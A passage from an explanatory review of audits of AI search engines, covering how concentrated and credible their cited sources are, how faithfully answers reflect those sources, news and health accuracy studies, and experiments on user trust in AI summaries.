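Sources were much more concentrated on Baidu, China's largest home-grown search engine. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, translated 500 English queries into Chinese and ran both versions on both engines in June and July 2026. The Gini coefficient was 0.895 for Baidu's Chinese AI summaries, compared with 0.500 for Google's Chinese summaries and 0.462 for its English ones. The sample sizes were similar enough that the Gini formula can't account for the gap. One web address supplied 27.1% of Baidu's references, and Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform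 and question-and-answer service were among its most frequent sources. Li and colleagues counted these services separately, so Baidu's total share is higher than any single address suggests. Owning these sites gives Baidu influence over both the answer and the pages a reader would use to check it.

### Do AI answers favour popular sites?

Two audits reached opposite results on whether AI Overviews favor popular sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary search results to the 1,000 most popular sites, and less often to less popular ones. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that AI Overviews used somewhat less popular sites than ordinary results did. In their data, 34% of the sites in AI Overviews ranked in the top 1,000, compared with 38% for ordinary results, and 85% ranked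 in the top million, compared with 89%.

The teams used different rankings. Aral and colleagues used Cisco's, which is based on how often devices on its network look up a web address, including lookups that software makes in the background. Kirsten and colleagues used Tranco, which combines several estimates of web traffic. A site can rank well on one list and poorly on the other, so a gap of four percentage points could easily reverse with a different list.

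The two audits also used different questions. Aral and colleagues ran mostly general questions, as if from users all over the world. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries, including product searches, questions people had typed into ChatGPT and questions about recent US executive orders, and their main results are for the United States. Timing probably explains little of the difference in results, since Kirsten and colleagues ran their queries in September 2025 and most of Aral and colleagues' data come from August to November that year.

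The two audits may agree about the most obscure sites. In Aral and colleagues' supplement, 23.3% of the sites in AI Overviews fell outside Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results. Kirsten and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, 15% against 11%. The supplement's figures fit poorly with Aral and colleagues' conclusion that AI search underrepresents the most obscure sites, but that conclusion rests on averages within each query, while the supplement's percentages may pool sites across all queries.

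Whether AI search seems to favour popular sites also depends on which part of the ranking one examines. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that determined when to search. Its sites on the Tranco list had a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary results (a lower number means a more popular site). But only 81% of its sites were on the list, so it also drew on more obscure ones. Engines differ considerably too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median Tranco rank was 713 for ChatGPT, close to Google's 746, but 3,912 for Copilot. These differences make it unsafe to generalise that AI search favours big sites or small ones. Applying both rankings to the same set of links would show how much of the dispute comes from the lists.

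### Are the sources more credible or less?

Studies also disagree about whether AI Overviews cite more credible sites than ordinary results do, and this dispute matters more for belief. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues found that sites in AI Overviews were more credible, averaging 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.645 for sites elsewhere on the same results page.

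| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Media Bias/Fact Check, in two classes | A continuous score from several expert and crowd ratings |
| Share rated, AI Overviews | 18.7% | 60.5% |
| Share rated, comparison links | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| Comparison links | Ordinary search results | All links on the first page, about 41 per page |
| Queries | Mostly general questions | Trending US searches, half of them about sports |
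| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |

The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates mainly news and other media outlets, so four fifths of the sites dropped out of the first comparison. Aral and colleagues also counted sites it rated medium credibility as low credibility. Their method would therefore report more "low credibility" sources if AI Overviews replaced some highly rated outlets with medium-rated ones, even if the number of disreputable sites cited did not rise.

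The second comparison depends heavily on which links the AI Overview is compared with. Xu and colleagues recorded 308,407 links on 7,583 pages, or about 41 per page, roughly four times the usual ten ranked results. Social media and other platforms without strong editorial control made up 41.4% of those links but only 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews. These platforms score low (Facebook gets 0.407, Reuters 1.000), so a page with many links to them makes the AI Overview look good by comparison. Xu and colleagues accept that this partly explains their result.

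The mix of topics can't explain this gap, however. The gap in favour of AI Overviews was statistically significant in 14 of 19 subject categories, including health (0.737 against 0.674) and science (0.769 against 0.675), and no category showed a significant gap the other way.

Both findings could be correct. AI Overviews may cite far fewer social media posts than the rest of the results page, but a slightly weaker selection of news outlets. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the two studies. Xu and colleagues' evidence is the better guide to AI Overviews in 2026, because it is newer and they rated about three times as large a share of the citations. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI Overview draws on better sources than the ten ranked results that a careful searcher would have read.

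Zhang and colleagues' audit shows how much a few sites can shift such averages. They used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for all eight systems. Bing scored best, and most of the AI engines fell between it and Google. But Bing's lead came largely from two sites, with 28% of its rated citations going to bing.com itself and another 9% to cambridge.org. Gemini scored worst, mainly because 41% of its rated citations went to Wikipedia, which Media Bias/Fact Check gives a middling rating. Yet few readers would trust an answer to a basic factual question, such as the boiling point of water, less because it cited Wikipedia.

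The same ratings cover political leaning. Aral and colleagues found fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones in AI Overviews than in ordinary search results, while Zhang and colleagues found that every engine they tested leaned somewhat left on average. These findings can both be true, because one list of sources can lean left but less so than another. Both also have limited coverage, because most cited sites have no rating.

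All of these scores rate whole websites, and a reputable site can carry a poor page. An AI answer can also misrepresent a good source it cites, which is a separate problem of claim fidelity.

### Sources the user would not have found

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Kirsten and colleagues, who collected a longer list of ordinary results, found that 53% of the sites were absent from the top 10 and 27% from the top 100. The most likely reason is that the system runs extra searches alongside the user's own.

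In AI answers, links to sites missing from the first page of search results had a higher average credibility than the other links (0.758 against 0.724), and only 3.4% of them led to social and similar platforms, against 18.5% of the others. But readers can't assume that scrolling down will show them the material behind an answer, so to check it they have to open the links in the answer itself.

### How far the engines differ

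The sources cited vary considerably by engine. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems and compared the 100 sites that each cited most. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results had about 81 sites in common (68% of all the sites on either list). GPT-4o-mini with web search shared only about 40 sites (24–25%) with each of those two lists.

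The types of source also differed. Encyclopedias and reference works supplied 27.3% of the GPT system's citations, compared with about 10% in both Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results. Social platforms supplied 0.1% of the GPT system's citations, compared with 8.5% in AI Overviews and 13.4% in ordinary results. Huang and colleagues call the outcome "answer bubbles", meaning that two people can ask the same question and receive answers from different sets of sources without knowing it.

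A list of citations can also suggest that an answer draws on more varied sources than it does. Huang and colleagues split the answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how likely each cited page was to support them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages supported 5.4 percentage points more of the answer than the average cited page, while social media and forum pages supported 22.1 points less. A reader who sees Reddit among the links may therefore think that ordinary people's experience shaped the answer more than it did. The size of this effect is uncertain because the method scores each page by its best-matching passage, which gives long pages more chances to match. When the team averaged over passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost vanished, so some of Wikipedia's advantage may be due to the length of its pages.

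The same system can also cite different sources when it is asked the same question again. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary results. The concepts in the answers changed much less. The gardener who asks again in the autumn could therefore get a similar answer with mostly new links and take it as fresh confirmation, even though the links don't show whether the new pages draw on a new report.

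When questions with a yes, no or mixed answer were repeated within five minutes, even the verdict changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the engine, although the settings were meant to minimise randomness. Google's AI Overview first denied and then affirmed that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. Someone who asks only once can't tell that the answer might change.

Asking a second engine may be a better check than asking the same one again, because the low overlap in sources means that the second engine's pages could contain independent evidence. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, Baidu's and Google's Chinese summaries had only 103 web addresses in common out of 3,183, yet their answers to the same questions were similar in meaning, with medians between 0.70 and 0.81 across the pairs of settings on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Such agreement could mean that independent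 sources confirm each other, or that both sets of sites repeat the same few facts from elsewhere. The similarity score can't distinguish these cases, and it may not even show agreement, since two texts about vinegar and weeds might well score high while giving opposite advice.

### Pages that AI wrote

AI wrote some of the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos took the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% among pages cited by Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

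The reliability of these figures depends on the detector's error rates. Pangram flagged none of the 200 human texts from before 2022 in one test. With so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 pages it flagged. It also flagged all 200 texts that the researchers generated with AI models. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, assuming that AI wrote them all. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16% as a lower bound. That is reasonable if the cited pages resemble the test texts, which were abstracts, encyclopedia entries, news articles and Reddit posts. Many of the flagged pages came from small health and environment sites, and for some of these pages a person may have done the research and used AI to tidy the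 prose.

An AI-written page can be accurate, but if a model composed it from other pages or from its training data, citing it adds a link to the answer without adding independent evidence. Readers would also find it nearly impossible to spot such a page. When the researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, none disclosed that AI had written them.

These results suggest that spreading citations more widely may not always be healthier. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, and the rest came from sites that the engines cite less often. Copilot had the lowest Gini coefficient and the largest share of AI-written pages, while ChatGPT had the highest coefficient and the smallest share. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but an engine that cites a wider range of sites will probably cite more AI-written pages. The audit did not cover ordinary search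 results, so it does not show whether someone using plain Google would have encountered fewer of these pages.

### A crowd reduced to one answer

Reddit is one website with millions of contributors, so counting domains doesn't measure the variety of voices within it. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search, which draws on posts and comments. They derived 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 advice or support communities, on subjects such as money, health and marriage. They submitted each question three times and compared the answers with 14.68 million comments from the threads the system had retrieved.

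Answers to the same question varied between runs, mostly because the system retrieved different threads. Within a thread, it strongly favoured already prominent comments that replied directly to the original post. It was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than comments about personal experience. When it did include personal experience, its rewriting weakened that experience further and used words such as "I" and "my" much less often.

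Earlier experiments reviewed by Goyal and colleagues found that existing votes influence later ones, so a comment can become prominent partly because it was already prominent. A thousand votes therefore represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements, and a list of links would not reveal this double counting. If the AI system restates that comment as general advice, the reader may be getting one person's experience presented as a community's conclusion. A reader of the original thread would see the same biased ranking, but could also see the replies from people for whom the advice had failed.

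### More topics from one publisher

Audits of links record what an engine offers, which may be quite different from what readers take in. A field experiment at *The Washington Post* came closer to measuring what readers take in. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper assigned 26,639 of them to ordinary search results. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

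Lee and colleagues studied whether AI answers narrow what each person reads and leave people with less in common. To measure common ground, they sorted the archive into 58 topics and took the 14 that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. People who saw AI answers consumed 69% more information on those topics.

To measure variety, they used the effective number of topics,

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

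where $p_i$ is the share of a person's reading that falls on topic *i*. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4. Someone who gives 70% to one topic and 10% to each of three others scores about 2.6. The average rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them, and the share of reading on the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. People had more in common and also ranged more widely, which is the opposite of what the worry predicts.

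Both results depend on counting an AI answer as consumed whenever it appeared on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, the shared topics reached slightly fewer readers with AI answers (35.1%) than without (36.9%), and the variety of an individual's reading did not differ significantly. Their method of assigning topics may also favour the answers, because they gave each answer the average topics of the articles it cited, and an average of five articles usually covers more topics than one article. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the finding held when they measured the answers' content in other ways and when they equalised how much each person consumed. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence of what the newspaper showed people than of what they learned.

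It also doesn't change the variety of publishers. Every article came from the *Post*, so the effective number of publishers was exactly 1 in both groups. A reader who moves from four topics to five still gets only one newsroom's choice of facts and experts on each. If the newsroom has made a mistake about a new drug, reading its articles on housing and baseball won't reveal it. Lee and colleagues make this distinction and note that, on services such as AI Overviews, a wider range of topics could coincide with a narrower range of publishers.

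Shared information carries its own risk when it comes from a single source. If the gardener's three neighbours all got their view of vinegar from the AI answer she read, their agreement is no more independent than the seven links were.

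## What is lost between the sources and the answer

Claim fidelity is whether the sources cited for a statement support it. Suppose the gardener's AI answer cites a page about a trial of vinegar on 100 weeds. The vinegar browned 90 of them within a day, but 70 of those 90 grew back within six weeks. The page also says that repeated spraying may work better. An answer based on this page could fail in at least five ways.

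| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The answer states that vinegar browned 60 of the 100 weeds. |
| Missing support | The answer adds that vinegar prevents moss, which the page never mentions. |
| Omitted qualification | The answer gives the 90 browned weeds but not the regrowth. |
| Hidden disagreement | The answer gives this trial's result alone, although another cited page describes a trial in which vinegar failed. |
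| Removed doubt | The answer states that repeated spraying works better, without the "may". |

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the gardener reads three sentences, all supported by the page: vinegar browned 90 of 100 weeds within a day in a trial, it is cheap, and it breaks down quickly in soil. She would reasonably conclude that vinegar gets rid of nine weeds in ten, but only 20 of the 100 stayed dead. Someone who compared each sentence with the page would still score the answer three out of three.

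Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing detail would change the reader's conclusion. Shortening alone can cause such an omission, but a chatbot may also select true statements that please its user.

### How one audit checked 98,020 claims

In their audit of AI Overviews from March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each text into single factual claims. For example, a sentence giving the dates and venues of a sports event became two claims, each reworded to make sense on its own. The model then compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

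| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% involved a contradiction or a conflict, and 7.0% were "omitted", meaning that the retrieved text had nothing on the point. One claim labelled incorrect was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

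An AI Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so although 11.0% of claims were unsupported, 58.1% of the 7,491 AI Overviews that the team could check had at least one unsupported claim. Most of these were still largely sound, and only 2.7% of all the AI Overviews had fewer than half their claims supported.

Fidelity was hardly related to the quality of the sources, with a correlation of about 0.045, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The credibility scores rate whole websites rather than individual pages, which could hide a modest relation. Still, the result suggests that Google could not fix the problem just by citing better sites, since the errors seem to arise when the model writes the text. A link to a university therefore gives the gardener little assurance that the sentence citing it is faithful.

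### What an automated checker can misjudge

Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the checker was too generous to the AI Overview. This is good evidence that the claims labelled unsupported lacked support in the text the checker had. It is weaker evidence about how many unsupported claims the checker missed, because the reviewers saw only 20 verdicts of "clear", the label given to 85% of all claims.

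The checker also lacked pages from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar platforms, which Xu and colleagues did not collect, so a claim taken from a Facebook post would look unsupported. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from AI Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported every one of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%, which Xu and colleagues treat as a floor. That floor is probably too low, because the audit counts a claim as unsupported if one cited page contradicts it, even if a Facebook post supports it. Removing only the claims labelled omitted gives a floor of about 6.7%.

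Pages can also change before the checker reads them. Only 48.2% of claims in the "climate" category were supported, mostly because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the team collected the pages. But this category included only 128 of the 7,583 AI Overviews, so it probably added less than one percentage point to the overall share of unsupported claims.

Other choices made the AI Overviews look better. One Overview said the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The checker labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported. The instructions for splitting the text also told the model to skip advice and recommendations. Advice to spray the weeds at midday would therefore not be checked, although it is the part the gardener is most likely to act on.

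The AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* and found support for only 67% of claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit. Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count. It also used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches. The two audits' results are much closer when counted by answer rather than by claim. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 56% of the correct answers in Oumi's later test contained something that the links did not fully support.

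Oumi's results also show that accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Google moved AI Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of overviews that answered the question correctly rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The accuracy figure covers only the question itself, so an answer could count as correct despite an error in the surrounding details.

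*Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) estimates that the remaining 9% amounts to about 616 million inaccurate answers a day. The estimate assumes that AI Overviews appear for half of all searches and that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA, which contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening. Google raised a similar objection to the questions. The Decoder adds that the test did not show whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

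### Pages that hardly shape the answer

Hidden disagreement is hard to detect by checking claims one at a time. If the answer uses one cited page and ignores another, every claim may have support. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly an answer draws on the pages it cites. From their estimates of how much of an answer each page supports, they calculated

$$\text{unevenness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-\bar{p}|$$

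where *K* is the number of cited pages, $p_k$ is the share that page *k* supports and $\bar{p}$ is the average of those shares. If three pages support 80%, 50% and 50% of an answer, the average is 60% and the unevenness is (20 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 13 percentage points.

The average was 17.7 points for AI Overviews and 16.4 for GPT-4o-mini with web search. On the 338 queries for which the team could score both systems, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant, so neither system clearly used its sources more evenly. Uneven use is sometimes justified, because some pages are less relevant or repeat other pages.

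Which pages go unused matters more. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone supported 13.8 percentage points less of the answer than the average cited page. This would be a problem for the gardener if the page about regrowth is the discouraging one. However, Huang and colleagues examined tone, page length and type of site separately, so tone may not be the cause. The negative pages may mostly have been short pages or forum posts, which also scored low.

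### Does searching remove doubt?

The same study, from March 2026, is the main evidence that AI search makes answers sound surer. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") and certainty words ("always", "never") in the answers to their 11,000 queries, and compared a model answering from memory with systems that search the web.

| System | Model | Words per answer | Tentative words | Certainty words |
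|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT without search | GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT with search | GPT-4o-mini | 140 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI Overviews | A Gemini model | 83 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The share of tentative words was 40% lower in GPT with search and 60% lower in AI Overviews, while the share of certainty words was 30% and 50% lower. Certainty words fell somewhat less, so the balance shifted towards certainty. Huang and colleagues conclude that searching removes hedging while preserving the language of confidence, but by their own figures confident wording also became less common.

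Only the two GPT rows compare the same model with and without search. AI Overviews use a different model, have a different format and appeared for only 57.8% of the queries, so search may not account for the whole 60% drop. Perplexity, running a Grok model, used tentative words 2.2% of the time, only slightly less than GPT without search.

Answer length explains much of the difference in the cleaner comparison. Multiplying the average share of tentative words by the average length gives roughly 2.2 tentative words per answer without search and 2.1 with it. The system with search hedged about as often per answer, but its answers were longer. For AI Overviews, the same calculation gives only about 0.8 tentative words per answer.

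The study also compared answers with other answers, not with the cited pages, so it doesn't show that the systems removed doubts their sources had expressed. Some loss of hedging may be justified, because a model that has just found the relevant page has less reason to hedge than one answering from memory. To measure removed doubt, researchers would have to compare each claim with its source and check whether the answer states it with more certainty.

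### How accurate are answers about the news?

The best-known audit by broadcasters is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity.

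The journalists found that 45% of the answers had a significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, while the other three systems ranged from 30% to 37%. Gemini's higher rate came mostly from sourcing, since all four systems had similar rates of accuracy problems (18–22%).

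Some errors changed the sense of a source only slightly. ChatGPT stated that police reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed a man's conviction, but according to the cited BBC article, they reopened it while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error materially unfair to the police. Perplexity changed a union leader's remark about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept it in quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

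The 45% figure calls for some caution. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The graders worked for the same broadcasters, which have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The figure is also getting old, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited it in July. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, but the first round used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison is rough.

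Newer systems did well on questions with one definite answer. Over two weeks in February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The average was 88.1%.

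In a one-day test in April, the models' average accuracy fell from 86.9% when they were given five answer options to about 71% when they were given none, as is the case with real users' questions. Accuracy also fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model, when the questions contained a subtle false premise, as they might if a user had misremembered a story.

Suzgun and colleagues traced 71.5% of the errors to models that found no relevant page or relied on a different one. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%. Such an answer can match its source and still not report what the article said. Misread pages caused only 3.3% of errors, and lost qualifiers, such as "proposed" becoming "enacted", caused 1.5%. But models have few chances to drop a qualifier when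 answering multiple-choice questions about single facts, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about longer answers.

The most favourable evidence comes from systems that summarise an article the user already has open, and so do not have to find the right page. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of US political news in February and March 2026. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% could not be verified from the article, but much of this was added background that tended to be accurate. Fewer than 1% of sentences contained outright invention.

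| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Not verifiable from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |

These results conflict less with the broadcasters' 45% than they seem to. Xia and colleagues counted sentences, while the broadcasters judged whole answers and marked them down for missing context. A typical browser summary had about ten sentences, so on average nearly two lacked full support. However, most of those faults were minor and might not have counted as significant under the broadcasters' standard.

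The summaries also changed the tone of the news. They toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2.3% of those that did not. About a third of articles that favoured or attacked a party received a more neutral summary. These changes could help readers judge the facts calmly, but they could also hide how urgent or disputed a matter is. The audit did not test readers, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

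### How accurate are answers about health?

Health audits produce very different results depending on what they measure. In Xu and colleagues' data, cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share for any subject, though this figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews. By contrast, epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) describes an audit in *BMJ Open* in which experts judged 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

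That audit, published in April 2026 by Tiller and colleagues, covered ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The epocrates summary gives neither the model versions nor the date of testing, so the rates may not describe the chatbots people use now. The researchers chose five areas where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The share of problematic answers was lower for vaccines (22%) and cancer (26%). Because of the choice of topics, the overall rate would probably be lower for a typical mix of health questions. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Their references had a median completeness of 40%.

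The two audits differed in their standards as well as in the systems and questions they covered. An answer can match its sources on every claim and still be unsafe because it leaves out who should not follow the advice. Huang and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues, which found that AI Overviews rarely included medical safeguards in response to searches about baby care and pregnancy. A missing warning would not lower the 94.8%, because that check covers only the claims an answer makes.

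## Whether users trust AI search summaries and check them

An error in an AI answer does little harm if readers doubt it or catch it by opening the cited pages. Researchers use "trust" for three things: what people say about AI in surveys, how they rate an answer in front of them, and whether they rely on it without checking. A person can show trust in one sense but not another. The gardener might tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI, but still rate its answer about vinegar as accurate and buy the vinegar without opening a link.

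### What people say in surveys

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. In the survey, 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% weren't sure. The share of readers was 72% among adults under 30 and lowest among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). The question was whether people ever read the summaries, so the 60% includes both people who have read one and people who read them every day.

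Pew Research Center had asked about trust six months earlier, in a survey of 5,153 adults. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 53% of those who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, though only 6% trusted them a lot. Another 46% had little or no trust in them, but 72% found them at least somewhat useful. Since those two shares add up to 118%, at least 18% found the summaries useful despite having little or no trust in them, which is possible because a doubtful answer can still suggest what to look for next.

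How much people say they trust AI depends on what the survey question asks about. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans about AI in general in February, 35% trusted it a fair amount or more and 58% trusted it little or not at all. In April, 60% of the 1,082 US citizens in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question, and 30% had used it for health advice. If both samples represent the public, some people who distrust AI also use it to look up answers.

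YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults for *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), which called trust "the defining challenge" for AI search. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*, written for marketers, adds that 28% of people who search online trusted information from AI assistants, compared with 70% for search engines. AI Overviews are written by an AI system but appear in a search engine, so someone who distrusts chatbots may still extend some of their trust in Google to an AI Overview.

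An older poll, reported in YouGov's *Should AI-generated search summaries replace traditional search?*, surveyed 1,167 US adults in February 2025. Of those polled, 33% rated AI summaries less trustworthy than ordinary search results, and about one in five rated them more trustworthy. When a summary appears, 38% said they read it, 36% skip it, 24% compare it with the links below and 17% check its sources. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people also said they verify AI answers, especially about health or politics.

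### An experiment with identical text

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the words of the answers the same and varied the presentation. This let them separate reactions to AI from reactions to what a particular answer says, which surveys can't do. They ran the experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US participants from the online panel Prolific. The answers came from an early version of AI Overviews and covered nine queries. Five concerned disputed policies, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about fighting inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines and the harmful effects of climate change.

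Each participant read all nine answers in random order and rated each one from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with an interested friend.

Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. One group of 814 read plain AI answers without links and knew that AI had written them. Another group of 842 read the same text laid out like an ordinary Google result, and the researchers told them that AI had not written it. The other four groups read AI answers with one added feature. The table shows the average difference between each other version and the plain AI answers, in points on the seven-point scales.

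| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with colours marking certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer after an explanation of the feature | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All these effects were small. The largest effect on trust, from the colours, was less than a sixth of a point, whereas ratings within a single group typically differed from the statistical model's predictions by more than a point.

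The finding that an AI label lowers trust is also fragile. In their main analysis, Li and Aral treated each participant's nine ratings as independent, although a trusting person will tend to give nine high ratings. In a stricter test, they randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times. About 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the observed 0.04 points, so the difference could easily be luck. The effect on sharing held up better (p = .024). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people hesitate to share an AI answer than that they trust it less. The layout changed along with the label, so either could have caused the hesitation.

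### Links that nobody needs to open

Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share, and both results passed the reshuffling test. Li and Aral then examined whether the links had to work and be relevant to have this effect. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one link replaced, using a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in this group saw three of the altered answers and four with only valid links.

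A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. A drop of much more than 0.05 points is unlikely. The estimate for irrelevant pages alone is far less precise, so a drop of 0.1 points remains possible there. Li and Aral replaced only one link in each answer, so the experiment didn't test a list made up entirely of false references.

This comparison excludes two answers because Google's original text was already faulty. One of them, on fighting inflation, included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are policies for fighting deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Reference links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title pointed to the mistake.

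Participants who had links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per answer. The count included all clicks on the page, even those on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. If all the extra clicks were on links, participants opened about one link for every three answers. They spent the extra time mainly on the first three answers. Li and Aral found no sign that participants whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer or later ones less.

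The most likely explanation is that most participants never discovered the bad links, rather than that they found a broken link and trusted the answer anyway. Trusting an answer slightly more because it cites sources can be sensible, since citations make errors easier to find. This becomes a problem when everyone trusts answers because they can be checked, but hardly anyone checks them.

### Colours, crowds and groups of users

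In the version with colours, green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found differing content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours.

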